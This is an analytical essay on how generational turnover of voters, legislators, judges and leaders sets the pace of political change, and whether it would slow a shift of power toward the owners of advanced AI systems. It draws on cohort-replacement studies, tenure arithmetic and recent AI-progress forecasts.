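# Generational turnover and the speed of political change when power shifts to AI owners

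## What generational turnover is and why AI puts it to the test

Generational turnover is the replacement of older people by younger ones, in the electorate and in positions of power. Voters die and others reach voting age. Judges retire, civil servants leave, legislators lose or give up their seats, and every ruler eventually leaves office. A country's politics can therefore change even if nobody changes their mind, though the change then takes about as long as the turnover does.

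A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. If those systems take over much of the work of governments and firms, power may move toward "AI owners", the people who control the systems and the computing power that runs them, through ownership or a position in a company. This definition includes a chief executive with few shares, but not a teacher whose pension fund holds a few. The question is how far generational turnover sets the pace of political change, and whether it would still slow a shift of power toward AI owners. Few researchers have studied that question as a whole. Researchers have measured turnover and, more recently, what AI does in politics and government, but conclusions about how the two are connected rest mostly on inference.

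### Cohorts and the idea of replacement

Demographers study turnover by following cohorts. Susan Carter's *Cohorts* defines a cohort as a group of people born at about the same time, such as between 1951 and 1960, and adds that people who married, migrated or finished school at the same time also form cohorts. Birth cohorts are the ones that matter for politics, because their members lived through the same events at the same age. *Historical Statistics of the United States*, the reference work that includes Carter's essay, gives the example of Americans born between about 1910 and 1925, who came of age in the Great Depression and fought in the Second World War. Events that large seem to affect people for life if they happen while those people are growing up.

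People usually call such a group a generation, but the word can also mean a length of time, an era, the biological process of procreation or the relation of parent to child. The encyclopedia entry *Cohort Analysis* recommends using it only for the relation of parent to child. "Generational turnover" has a looser meaning, the replacement of older people by younger ones, whether or not they are related.

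In *The Problem of Generations*, written in German in the late 1920s, the sociologist Karl Mannheim (1952) traces the idea of generational turnover to two older thought experiments. David Hume imagined people succeeding one another like butterflies, with each generation vanishing before the next appeared. If they were also rational enough to pick the government that suited them, each generation could choose its form of state afresh. Hume thought governments need continuity because real generations overlap. Auguste Comte argued that progress would slow down if people lived longer, because the old would restrain it for longer, and would speed up if lives were half as long. But he thought turnover could also be too fast, because a society would then never exhaust the possibilities of any one way of life.

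Mannheim found this too mechanical. He argued that birth and death explain why people come and go, but not what they do with the society they enter. In his own thought experiment, one generation lives forever and no other follows. Such a society lacks "fresh contact", his term for what happens when people meet ideas and institutions they had no hand in making. Newcomers see these from a different distance, keep some and drop the rest. Without newcomers, he wrote, any established basic attitude or social pattern would probably persist.

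Mannheim accepted that adults can also come to see their world afresh, as a peasant might after moving to town, or an emigrant in a new country. In a society of immortals, this could make up for the lack of new generations only if people's minds stayed elastic enough to start again at any time, and he thought ordinary minds were not. A person's first impressions settle into a natural view of the world, which shapes the meaning of later experiences, even those that contradict it. The notion of "formative years" similarly holds that people's political views are most open to influence in late adolescence and early adulthood.

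In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, first published in 1965, the demographer Norman Ryder (1985) argued that a society outlives its members because a new cohort enters it every year, a process he called "demographic metabolism". Each new cohort may threaten the society's stability, but it also gives the society a chance to transform itself. Cohorts differ because the content of schooling changes, young people influence one another, and each cohort lives through different historical events.

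Both essays offer theoretical reasons why replacement could drive political change. They don't establish how much of any particular change it accounts for, since people also change their views during their lives. Mannheim also warned against assuming that the young are progressive. In the Germany of his day, some student associations stood well to the right of the old liberals. He thought that whether young people become radical or reactionary depends mainly on the opportunities the existing order gives them. The theory therefore gives reason to expect younger legislators to hold different views from older ones, but not to expect them to resist AI owners more.

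Institutions also weaken the effect. Mannheim cites François Mentré, a French writer on generations, who observed that the rhythm of generations shows much more clearly in free groupings, such as salons and literary circles, than in institutions, which set lasting patterns of behaviour and keep newcomers from showing their originality. A young official who joins a court or ministry, for example, inherits its forms, precedents and files, and may spend years doing what her predecessor did.

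### Delay and the limit on entrenchment

Turnover has two distinct effects on power. It delays change, because people with new views need votes and seats, which become available slowly. It also limits entrenchment, because a group that has captured an institution must win it again each time one of its members leaves. The philosopher William MacAskill calls death a "natural brake". Comte worried that longer lives would delay change. Mannheim's immortal generation is an extreme case of entrenchment. It is an example of what writers on the long-term future call lock-in, a state in which some feature of society, such as who rules or by what values, becomes very unlikely to change.

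A judge's retirement can remove a check on the current government or loosen an earlier government's hold on the court, depending on who held the seat and who gets to fill it. Suppose a court votes five to four to strike down a law that lets a welfare agency hand its decisions to a private company's AI system. If one of the five judges in the majority retires, the government can replace her with someone who will allow the change. Now suppose five judges, all appointed by one government, had instead upheld the law against the wishes of every later government. When one of them retires, the earlier government's hold on the court begins to break.

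Slow turnover therefore protects whatever arrangement is already in place, so it is neither safe nor dangerous in itself. Before power shifts to AI owners, it helps people who want to keep things as they are. If the shift has already happened, it helps the AI owners. Fast turnover has the opposite effect in each case.

### What a shift of power would need, and from whom

Suppose AI owners came to decide matters that public bodies decide now. How much consent would they need on the way?

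If AI owners wanted the transfer of power to be open and lawful, they would need many people to cooperate. Legislators would have to pass a statute that gives a company some public authority, say over licences or benefits, or exempts it from rules that bind its competitors. Voters would have to elect those legislators, or at least not vote them out afterwards. Judges would have to uphold the statute when somebody sued. Officials would have to sign the contracts, connect the company's systems to the government's records and act on the systems' output. People in any of these groups can refuse, and if enough of them do, the AI owners must persuade them, remove them or wait for their successors. To this extent, turnover slows the transfer much as it slows any other reform.

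But much of such a shift could happen without new laws or new people in office. A company can buy more computers, hire more researchers and train a stronger model under ordinary property and company law. A ministry that already has authority to buy software can buy a system that drafts its decisions. The official who signs them keeps her post and her legal responsibility, but may in time sign whatever the system drafts. A legislator's office can use the same system to summarise bills. The company can then change the system's behaviour in an update, without any vote or appointment. This is reasoning from how purchasing and company law usually work, not a finding about any one government.

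When that happens, the delay instead affects the people who want to stop the shift. They need a statute, a court ruling or new instructions for a regulator, and they have to get these from the legislators and judges now in office. If Mannheim was right about first impressions, some of those officials will understand the new systems through an idea of software that they formed decades ago. This is conjecture, but it shows how slow turnover might help AI owners as well as hinder them.

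### Decades against a few years

The writers Mannheim reviewed disagreed about how long a generation lasts. Some said 15 years, but most said 30, reasoning that people spend their first 30 years learning and leave public life at about 60. The statistician Gustav Rümelin added the average age at which men married to half the average period in which a marriage produced children, and got roughly 36 years for Germany and 34 for France. People now live longer and many stay in office well past 60, so these figures are probably somewhat short for politics today.

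An entire electorate takes even longer to replace. If people vote for about sixty years and cohorts are equal in size, one in sixty voters leaves each year, and the last of today's voters will not leave until the 2080s. The majority can shift long before then.

Current forecasts have AI advancing much faster than generations turn over. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. This second forecast matters more for politics because white-collar work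 includes nearly everything that the staff of a ministry, a court or a parliament does.

Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and they project that forward in several ways. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives the end of 2027, while using people's own reports of how much AI helps them gives the middle of 2028. The methods agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they rely heavily on figures about one company.

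The forecasters have had to correct themselves in both directions. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4 percent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario they had helped to write the year before and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to about 75 percent. The scenario had placed the run from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At the 65 percent pace, it would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

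Google's October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), is more cautious. It finds that AI has brought no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Yet by the end of November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, though both can be true if AI speeds up many steps of the work while other steps still hold back the whole. Neither comes from a disinterested party, since an executive has reason to advertise progress and a company that assesses its own risks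 has reason to find them modest.

The disagreement matters less than one might expect for the comparison with turnover. The November forecast was published less than fourteen months before the end of 2027, and in that time, by the rough arithmetic above, new voters would replace about 2 percent of the electorate. If the forecast proved ten times too short, the wait would still be under twelve years and the share about a fifth. The gap between the pace of AI and the pace of turnover could close if AI progress stalled for a long time, or if institutions took a long time to let the systems do what they can do. The second possibility is the more serious objection, because none of these forecasts is about political power. A system that can do all the work of a ministry does not run the ministry until somebody lets it, and how long that takes depends partly on the people who hold the posts.

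### Speeding turnover up, stopping it, making it irrelevant

AI might leave turnover as it is, or it could change it in three ways. The effect may differ for voters, officials and seat-holders (the legislators, party leaders and judges whose posts open to others only when they leave).

AI could speed up turnover, so that posts change hands sooner than they would through death, retirement and elections. A government that depends on its officials' knowledge has to put up with some who obstruct it. If an AI system can do their work, the government loses much less by dismissing them.

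AI could stop generational turnover in two ways. Medical research with AI might lengthen the lives of rulers and owners, keeping them in place. Or organisations might give the work of their junior staff to machines and so train no successors. Some institutions would then roughly resemble the undying generation that Mannheim imagined as a thought experiment.

Or AI could make turnover irrelevant. People would still die, retire and lose elections at the usual rate, but they would no longer make the decisions. A new minister would bring new convictions, but she would get her options, briefings and draft orders from the same system her predecessor used, on terms set by the company behind it.

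Records of who held which post, and for how long, would reveal the first two of these changes, because terms of office would get shorter or longer. The same records would not reveal whether turnover had become irrelevant. For that, researchers would have to check whether decisions still change when the person making them does. Even this evidence would be hard to interpret, because a steady civil service also keeps many decisions the same from one minister to the next.

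## How far electorates change through new voters and how far through changed minds

Researchers divide a change in public opinion into two parts. "Cohort replacement" comes from older cohorts dying and younger ones reaching adulthood, and "within-cohort change" comes from members of the same cohort changing their views. Deaths and eighteenth birthdays occur at a nearly constant rate, which limits how fast cohort replacement can shift opinion. Within-cohort change has no such limit, but it may also not happen or may reverse.

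### Splitting a change into its two parts

The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published a widely used method for telling the two apart in 1989. It requires a survey that puts the same question to a new sample of people every year or so. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, set out the steps. Researchers pool the answers from every year and fit a linear regression that predicts a person's opinion from the year of the survey and the person's year of birth:

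opinion = constant + (year slope × survey year) + (birth-year slope × birth year)

The year slope is how far opinion moves each year among people born in the same year. Multiplying it by the number of years between the first and last surveys gives the within-cohort change. The birth-year slope is the difference in opinion between people born one year apart who answer the same survey. Multiplying it by the rise in the sample's average birth year gives the change due to cohort replacement. The two parts rarely add up exactly to the observed change because opinions do not move in straight lines.

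Suppose new voters replace 2 percent of an electorate each year, and support for a law is 30 percentage points higher among those entering than among those leaving. Support then rises by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points a year, or 3 points in five years and 10 points in about 17, without anybody changing their mind. Now suppose that support within every cohort also rises by 1 point a year. Total support then rises by 1.6 points a year, with cohort replacement contributing less than two-fifths of the increase. At that rate, support rises 8 points in five years and 10 points in a little over six.

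Both assumptions are somewhat generous. Kranjac and Wagmiller's results imply that the average birth year of American adults rose by about 0.92 years per calendar year between 1973 and 2018. If people join the electorate at 18 and leave it at about 78, roughly 1.5 percent of it is replaced each year, not 2 percent. This estimate is inferred from survey data on adults and ignores immigration and population growth, but it is close to the one in sixty that a sixty-year voting life would give. At 1.5 percent, the 10-point rise takes about 22 years.

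A 30-point gap is also unusually wide. Even on same-sex relationships, which divide the generations more than most subjects do, Kranjac and Wagmiller find a difference of 0.42 points per birth year, or about 25 points between people born sixty years apart. With a 10-point gap, cohort replacement would move opinion by less than one point in five years.

### A change that sped up

Kranjac and Wagmiller applied the method to 39,772 answers to a question in the General Social Survey (GSS), which has surveyed American adults since 1972. The question asked whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. Counting only "not wrong at all" as acceptance, they found that acceptance rose from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 58.3 percent in 2018. They analysed the whole period and three shorter ones: before the rapid change began, during the fierce debates of the 1990s, and from about the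 time Massachusetts became the first state to legalise same-sex marriage. All figures in the table below are in percentage points, and the yearly rates are each part divided by the length of the period.

| Period | Total change | Within-cohort change | Cohort replacement | Within-cohort, per year | Replacement, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 | −0.26 | 0.27 |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
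| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | 21.0 | 8.2 | 1.31 | 0.51 |
| 1973–2018 | 47.0 | 27.2 | 17.4 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

Cohort replacement never added much more than half a point a year. Nearly all of the acceleration came from within-cohort change, which went from a slow decline to a gain of 1.3 points a year. The modest rise in cohort replacement's contribution is uncertain, because it appears in a linear regression but not in a logistic one. Between 2014 and 2018 acceptance rose by 9 points. At half a point a year, cohort replacement would account for only about 2 of them.

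Support for same-sex marriage followed a similar course. According to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*, support rose after 2004 from 20 to 49 percent among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, and from 45 to 78 percent among those born after 1980. The older group moved almost as far as the younger one, although its formative years had ended decades earlier.

Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest several causes: the public argument turned from religion and morality to civil rights, more people came to know someone who was openly gay, and states began to change their laws. Their method cannot test these explanations because it uses only survey year and birth year. Opinion may also have influenced the law as much as the law influenced opinion.

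What people live through when young explains only part of the effect of cohort replacement. When the researchers adjusted for changes in education, religious attendance, ethnicity, family structure, region and political views, the estimated effect fell by 46 percent over the whole period, and by 60 to 70 percent within the shorter ones. So new cohorts seem to have been more accepting partly because more of their members had, for instance, been to university or stopped going to church. The size of the correction is hard to interpret, though, because a cohort's political views may also come from what its members lived through when young.

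### Age, period and cohort

Every estimate of this kind also faces the difficulty of separating three effects. Opinions can differ because people are at different ages (an age effect), because of what is happening in the survey year (a period effect) or because people grew up at different times (a cohort effect). But a person's age is the survey year minus the year of birth, so researchers cannot vary one of the three while holding the other two constant.

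A single survey cannot distinguish age effects from cohort effects, because its older respondents also grew up earlier. Following one cohort over time mixes age effects with period effects, because its members grow older as the years pass. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, review decades of attempts to separate the three effects and find little agreement on how to do it.

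A little algebra shows what this does to Firebaugh's method. Let *a*, *p* and *c* be the true yearly effects of age, period and cohort:

opinion = (*a* × age) + (*p* × year) + (*c* × birth year)

Since age is year minus birth year, this is the same as:

opinion = (*a* + *p*) × year + (*c* − *a*) × birth year

The year slope is therefore the period effect plus the age effect, and the birth-year slope is the cohort effect minus the age effect. The data determine these two combinations but not the three separate effects. As Fosse and Winship note, adding any number to both the age and cohort effects and subtracting it from the period effect leaves the predictions unchanged.

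Kranjac and Wagmiller conclude from the 1973–1991 figures in the table that more tolerant cohorts were replacing less tolerant ones, while the members of each cohort grew less tolerant as they aged. But the figures would look almost the same if cohorts did not differ at all and everybody became less accepting by about a quarter of a point with each year of age. Acceptance within each cohort would then fall by a quarter of a point a year, and in any one survey younger people would be more accepting than older ones by a quarter of a point per year of age. The method would report negative within-cohort change and positive cohort replacement of about the same size. On that reading, no lasting generational change was under way before 1991.

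The later figures are harder to explain by ageing. Fosse and Winship point out that the ambiguity affects only straight-line effects, and that researchers can still detect bends and jumps. An age effect that stayed the same over the decades could not have turned a yearly loss of 0.26 points into a yearly gain of 1.31, so something about the times must have changed.

The ambiguity matters most for forecasts. In the worked example, support rises by 0.6 points a year only if the new voters keep their views for life. If they are more favourable because they are young, they will move towards their parents' views as they age. The gap between young and old will then appear in survey after survey, but overall support will not change.

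In a 2007 study, the sociologists Nicholas Danigelis, Melissa Hardy and Stephen Cutler compared age groups among 46,510 Americans in the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2004. Live Science's *Busting Myth, People Turn More Liberal With Age* reports that they found more people moving in a liberal direction than in a conservative one. The headline overstates the role of age, because the country was also changing as these people grew older. On premarital sex and divorce, older Americans became more conservative, but so did younger ones, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2008). When old and young move the same way, changes in society are a more likely cause than aging. The study is better evidence that people still change their minds in old age than that aging makes them more liberal.

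### Settled views and passing moods

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) studied how often adults change their minds. They examined answers to 183 questions from the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014, with each person interviewed three times at two-year intervals. Suppose a woman's second answer differs from her first. If she has really changed her mind, her third answer should resemble the second more than the first. If she has a settled view and her answers merely vary around it, the first and second answers should predict the third about equally well.

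Kiley and Vaisey found that most apparent changes in adults' views probably did not last, though views on gay rights were among the exceptions. Their study is the best direct evidence that adults' views are mostly settled, but four years is too short to reveal a drift that takes twenty. People who did not revise their opinions on familiar subjects might still revise them if something new forced them to reconsider.

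In the lecture slides *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, Vaisey (2023) concludes that most cultural change today comes from cohort replacement, though prominent issues may be exceptions. He attributes about 85 percent of the change in American attitudes to interracial marriage to cohort replacement. The slides introduce a hierarchical model for separating age, period and cohort effects. Fosse and Winship criticise models of this type for relying on assumptions with little theoretical basis. The exact figure therefore deserves less trust than the conclusion that cohort replacement accounts for most of the change.

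Attitudes to the roles of men and women fall in between. Cotter, Hermsen and Vanneman (2011), in *The End of the Gender Revolution?*, found that cohort replacement explains about half of the shift towards equality in the GSS between 1974 and 1994. Attitudes hardly changed between 1994 and 2008, and differences between cohorts do not explain the standstill well. Older people kept dying and younger ones kept coming of age during those years, so turnover alone does not guarantee that a trend will continue.

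### Why some issues wait

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, tried to explain why issues differ. They took 56 questions that the World Values Survey had asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020, and had 802 people from those countries rate how hard their compatriots would find each one to discuss. The researchers suspected that people rarely revise opinions they rarely discuss, either because those opinions are central to how they see the world or because they seldom hear what others think.

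For each question, the researchers compared two models. The first predicts opinions from people's birth cohort alone, and the second also lets every cohort's opinion rise or fall steadily over time. They divided the variation that the first model explains by the variation that the second explains. A ratio near 1 means that the first model explains almost as much as the second, while a low ratio means that opinions changed considerably within cohorts.

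Harder topics had modestly higher ratios in all eight countries. A topic one standard deviation harder tended to have a ratio about 0.15 higher. Large changes in opinion on divorce, euthanasia or abortion came mostly from differences between cohorts. Confidence in institutions tended to change within cohorts. In Argentina, for example, confidence in the courts changed around the time the former military rulers were tried. Most opinions, however, barely changed in four decades.

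The ratio is a reasonable way to rank issues, but it does not give the share of a change that cohort replacement caused. A lasting gap between old and young raises the ratio even when it contributes little to the change over time. In the researchers' own simulation of a society where cohorts differ and also change their views, the ratio was 0.72. So the ratio of about 0.67 for attitudes to homosexuality in the United States does not contradict Kranjac and Wagmiller's finding that most of the change in those attitudes was within cohorts.

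People in most of the eight countries rated abortion among the hardest subjects to discuss. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations in the United States?* reports minimal differences between generations in the GSS and larger ones between survey years. Support for legal abortion fell during Ronald Reagan's presidency, recovered in the 1990s, dropped sharply in the early 2000s and then drifted upward, reaching its highest point in 2022. This does not fit the idea that opinion on hard subjects changes through new cohorts. The mismatch may partly arise because the World Values Survey asks whether abortion is justifiable rather than whether it should be legal. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey also looked only for steady trends, so their method would miss opinion that swings one way and then back.

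### From opinions to votes

People can change their opinions without changing their party. *Electoral change through generational replacement* (Rekker, 2024) pooled 258 election surveys of about 462,000 voters in 21 Western democracies between 1948 and 2021. Separating the effects of age, period and cohort requires assumptions. Rekker placed each voter in one of seven generations and one of four life stages, assumed no further differences within each group, and let every election have its own effect. A different grouping gave the same generational patterns, which makes the results more credible but does not prove the assumptions.

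Rekker found that growing older has only a small effect on how people vote, and that generations differ much more. In Britain, after adjusting for age, the Conservative share of the vote was 3.3 times as large among people born before 1910 as among those born after 1996. In the two-party systems he studied, each generation since the baby boomers has been more likely than the last to vote for the main party of the left.

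Yet cohort replacement has so far done little to change election results. Rekker compared the trend in support for each type of party before and after accounting for cohort replacement, and found that it made a clear difference for only two. Green parties gained because each new generation was more willing to vote for them, and Christian democratic parties lost support as voters who grew up before the Second World War died. The widest gaps are between baby boomers and both millennials and the generation after them, and most baby boomers are still voting. Rekker expects their replacement to matter more in the coming decades if young people vote and the older parties fail to adapt.

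By contrast, cohort replacement cannot explain much of the far right's growth, because far-right support does not rise or fall steadily from one generation to the next and is highest among people born between 1965 and 1980. Far-right parties must have gained mainly among people who were already old enough to vote, either by winning them from other parties or by getting them to the polls.

### Where attitudes to AI might fall

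On this evidence, the views most likely to change mainly through new cohorts are personal convictions that people form early and that later events seldom challenge, such as those about interracial marriage or divorce. Long-standing party loyalties can change the same way. Judgements about how well an institution is doing its job can change within a few years. So can views on an issue that dominates public debate, especially when people meet new arguments or find that it affects someone they know. Such changes can also reverse, as views on abortion have.

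Attitudes to AI are too new to show whether they change mainly through new voters or through changed minds. Chatbots that can discuss almost anything became widely used only in late 2022. At 1.5 percent a year, new voters have since replaced about 6 percent of an electorate like the American one. Even if their views differed by 30 points from those of the voters they replaced, overall opinion would shift by less than 2 points. Any large change in opinion about these systems so far must have come mostly from people changing their minds.

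Judging by how people have viewed courts and armies, trust in AI owners probably changes in the same way as confidence in institutions. Most voters had no opinion of these companies in their youth, and a serious accident, a wave of dismissals or a medical breakthrough could change what people of every age think of them. Beliefs about how much power private owners should have, or whether a machine may decide a person's case, are likely to change more slowly because they draw on older convictions about property, government and fairness. An AI company could therefore lose the public's trust within a year while voters remained as divided as before over whether the state should take control of its systems.

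If power shifted to AI owners over five years, cohort replacement would move opinion by only 3 points in that time, even under the worked example's generous assumptions. That could decide a close election, but it could not turn a 40 percent minority into a majority. The outcome would depend far more on whether existing voters changed their minds, including under the influence of AI systems.

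## How long legislators, party leaders and judges keep their seats

A change in public opinion reaches the law through legislators, party leaders and judges. Some of them adopt the new view. When they don't, the law can't change until they leave, so the delay depends on how long people usually stay in these posts.

### How fast seats open

Suppose the members of some body stay for T years on average. If they leave at even intervals, as they do when fixed terms end in rotation, the share of members who have gone after t years is

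share replaced = t/T (up to 100 percent)

If members leave at random, each seat still has a 1/T chance of opening in a given year, but some vacancies occur in seats that have already changed hands. The share is then smaller:

share replaced = 1 − e^(−t/T)

If members stay ten years on average, half have left after five years under the first formula and 39 percent under the second. Even the second formula overestimates turnover where a few seats change hands repeatedly while veterans hold others for decades.

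When the US Congress convened in January 2025, members of the House of Representatives had served 8.6 years on average and senators 11.2, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Careers* (2025). It is easy to get T wrong from these averages because they count only service so far. If all members stayed equally long and left at even intervals, those in office would on average be halfway through their service, and T would be twice the average served so far. T would be about equal to that average if departures were random.

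Counting newcomers gives a better estimate. In *How "wave babies" took over Congress*, Radcliffe and Marriner (2026) report an average of 58 new House members per election from 1998 to 2016 and 81 since then. The House has 435 seats and an election every two years, so T was about 15 years in the earlier period (2 × 435 ÷ 58) and is now about 10.7. They also found that 60 percent of new members are still in the House after three terms. The random formula predicts 67 percent at the older rate and 57 percent at the newer one, so it fits the House fairly well.

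US Supreme Court justices stay much longer. The six who left between 2009 and 2022 had served 28 years on average. The table uses 27 years for a top court, which gives a nine-seat court one vacancy every three years. For party leaders, the table uses Britain's Conservatives, who had ten leaders between February 1975 and November 2024, or one every five years. A party leadership is a single post, so the table shows the chance that it changes hands.

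| Body | Average stay in years | Replaced in five years, even intervals | Replaced in five years, random departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House, 1998–2016 rate | 15 | 33% | 28% |
| US House, rate since 2016 | 10.7 | 47% | 37% |
| Nine-seat court, life tenure | 27 | 19% | 17% |
| Nine-seat court, fixed 18-year terms | 18 | 28% | does not apply |
| British Conservative leadership | 5 | 100% | 63% |

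Party leaders' tenures vary the most. Nancy Pelosi led the House Democrats for 20 years, and Mitch McConnell led the Senate Republicans for 18. With tenures that long, the chance of a change of leader within five years falls below a quarter.

Legislators also tend to leave in waves. Congress is losing almost a quarter of its members with the November 2026 elections, 110 from the House and 19 from the Senate, according to an Associated Press analysis in ABC News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026). Green and Hunter (2026) report in *Congress gets a historic overhaul from every direction* that the Senate is heading for its largest class of newcomers since 1946. A wave like this can bring in a new majority much faster than the averages suggest, but that majority may not last. Radcliffe and Marriner find that only 37 percent of the members who arrived in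 earlier waves without having held elected office kept their seats for four terms in a row.

High turnover does not necessarily make a legislature younger, either. The 2026 elections changed the Senate's party balance far more than its age. The new Senate will be less than a year younger on average than the outgoing one was at its start, according to New York Times figures quoted in Political Wire's *The Senate's Average Age Barely Budges* (2026). Senators who stay are two years older than they were then, so if a fifth of the seats change hands, the newcomers have to be ten years younger on average than the people they replace to keep the average age the same.

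### A court of nine

On a nine-seat court where judges stay for 27 years, a government needs about 15 years to fill five seats if vacancies come evenly. Fixed terms of 18 years would open a seat every two years and cut the wait to ten years.

The wait is longer when judges leave at random, because some vacancies occur among judges who joined later. On average, the first of the nine original judges leaves after 27/9 = 3 years, the next of the remaining eight after another 27/8 = 3.4 years, and so on. Five of the original nine have left after about 20 years.

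The majority on a closely divided court can change sooner. If five judges outvote four, replacing one of the five may be enough, and if departures are random, the first of them leaves after 27/5 = 5.4 years on average. But judges with life tenure can often choose when to retire. Anthony Kennedy in 2018 and Stephen Breyer in 2022 left the US Supreme Court under a president of the same party as the one who appointed them. A judge can therefore be replaced without changing how the court rules. Fixed terms would take the choice of when to leave away from judges.

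The political scientist Robert Dahl made the classic argument that appointments keep a court close to the governing majority in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957). He calculated that a new justice had joined the Supreme Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to make about two appointments in a four-year term. He concluded that the court's policy views never differ for long from those of the national lawmaking majority.

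Longer tenures have weakened that argument. One appointment every 22 months on a court of nine implies an average tenure of about 16.5 years. If the average rises to 27 years, a president can expect 1.3 appointments in a term instead of 2.2. If departures are random, the chance of getting none, as Jimmy Carter did, rises from 11 to 26 percent. Some governments have changed the retirement rules or purged the court rather than wait for vacancies.

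### Whether seat-holders change their minds

All this arithmetic would matter less if people in office changed their views as readily as voters did on same-sex relationships.

Members of Congress mostly keep the same ideological position throughout their careers, according to political scientist Keith Poole's *Changing Minds? Not in Congress!* (2007). Poole used recorded votes to place members on a left-right scale. He found that models that let a member's position move over a career explained the votes little better than models that held it fixed.

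Sean Theriault reached a somewhat different result in *Party Polarization in the US Congress* (2006). He split the growing distance between the two parties since the early 1970s into "member replacement" and "member adaptation", much as Firebaugh's method splits a change in public opinion. Replacement accounted for about two-thirds of the growth and adaptation for the rest. The two findings are compatible, since many small shifts in the same direction can add up to a third of a trend even if each member stays close to where they began.

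Both studies measure a member's overall position relative to colleagues, which can hide a change of mind on a single subject. In the spring of 2013 a string of Democratic senators, and two Republicans, announced within weeks of one another that they now supported same-sex marriage. Few of them changed much on taxes or defence. Legislators might change their minds on AI in the same way, because most have little voting record on it and the parties have not had decades to settle their positions. This is a guess based on the nature of the issue, but it makes Poole's result weak evidence about how legislators will vote on AI.

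Judges seem to shift ideologically more than legislators do. *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein et al., 2007) estimated each justice's position term by term and found that nearly every one since the 1930s had moved left or right, some more than once. Harry Blackmun, whom Richard Nixon appointed as a conservative in 1970, ended his career among the court's most liberal members. Some apparent drift may come from changes in the cases that reach the court rather than in the justices' views. The conservative writer Helen Andrews (2026), in *The Last Boomer Revolution*, notes that long-serving justices in recent decades have tended to become less conservative, though people are usually expected to grow more conservative with age.

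A plausible reason for the difference is that a judge with life tenure faces no party primary or re-election. A government that picks a judge for her views on the limits of corporate power can predict her votes fairly well in her first few years, but much less well by her twentieth. This drift in judges' views weakens an earlier government's influence over a court even when no judge leaves. It could just as easily undo a majority that had been restraining AI owners.

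### Old leaders and long-serving leaders

Ritchie (2026), in *One in ten people are older than 65*, compiled the ages of current leaders in more than 140 countries and found that three in four people live in a country whose leader is over 65. The share is that high, even though the median leader is about 64, because populous countries tend to have older leaders. Pew Research Center's *As Trump turns 80, who are the oldest* (2026) gives a similar median of 63 for 186 countries.

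In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average age of heads of government fell from above 60 in 1950 to about 54, according to figures in Marginal Revolution's *Why does America have such old leaders?* (2020). The worldwide average is slightly above 60 in the 2020s (Stockemer and Kolodziejczyk, *The Age of World Leaders*, 2025), which makes presidents and prime ministers older on average than ministers or legislators.

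A leader's years in office matter more to the pace of change than the leader's age. None of the 25 liberal democracies in Ritchie's data has a leader who has served more than ten years, while some autocrats have ruled for over four decades. Paul Biya of Cameroon is 93 and has been president for about 44 years. Donald Trump is 80, but the US constitution allows a president only two elected terms. An old leader who recently took office in a democracy may hold the views of an older cohort, but will probably leave within a few years. In many autocracies, the ruler stays until he dies or someone forces him out.

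### The dispute over gerontocracy

In 2026 the law professor Samuel Moyn argued in *Gerontocracy in America* that old people hold too much power and wealth in the United States. According to Andrews, Moyn says that the median age in Congress has risen from 53 in the decades before 1990 to over 60, and that the median voter is 52 in general elections but was 65 in the 2024 primaries. The current figure for Congress looks slightly high, because Pew Research Center's *Age and generation in the 119th Congress* puts the median at 57.5 in the House and 64.7 in the Senate, and the House has more than four times as many members.

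*The dictatorship of the elderly* (Moyn, 2026) relies partly on psychology. "Fluid" intelligence, which psychologists associate with originality, peaks in people's twenties, while "crystalline" intelligence, which comes from experience, grows through their sixties. This is a better argument for having some young people in a legislature than for removing the old ones, and it hardly applies to judges, whose work depends heavily on accumulated knowledge.

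Moyn wants an age limit of 65 or 70 for political office, and an age limit for Supreme Court justices too. He would abolish the Senate and weight votes by age, so that a vote counts seven times for people in their twenties, six times for people in their thirties, and so on down to once for people in their eighties. He would make the welfare state more generous to the old to reconcile them to losing power.

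Moyn's weighted vote would probably change results less than it seems to. In an electorate spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80, people under 50 cast half the votes now and would have two-thirds of the weight under his scheme. The average age of voters, weighted by their votes, would fall from 50 to about 43.5. Kranjac and Wagmiller found a gap of 0.42 points per birth year in views on same-sex relationships, so the weighted result on that issue would shift by less than 3 points, which cohort replacement alone has achieved in about seven years.

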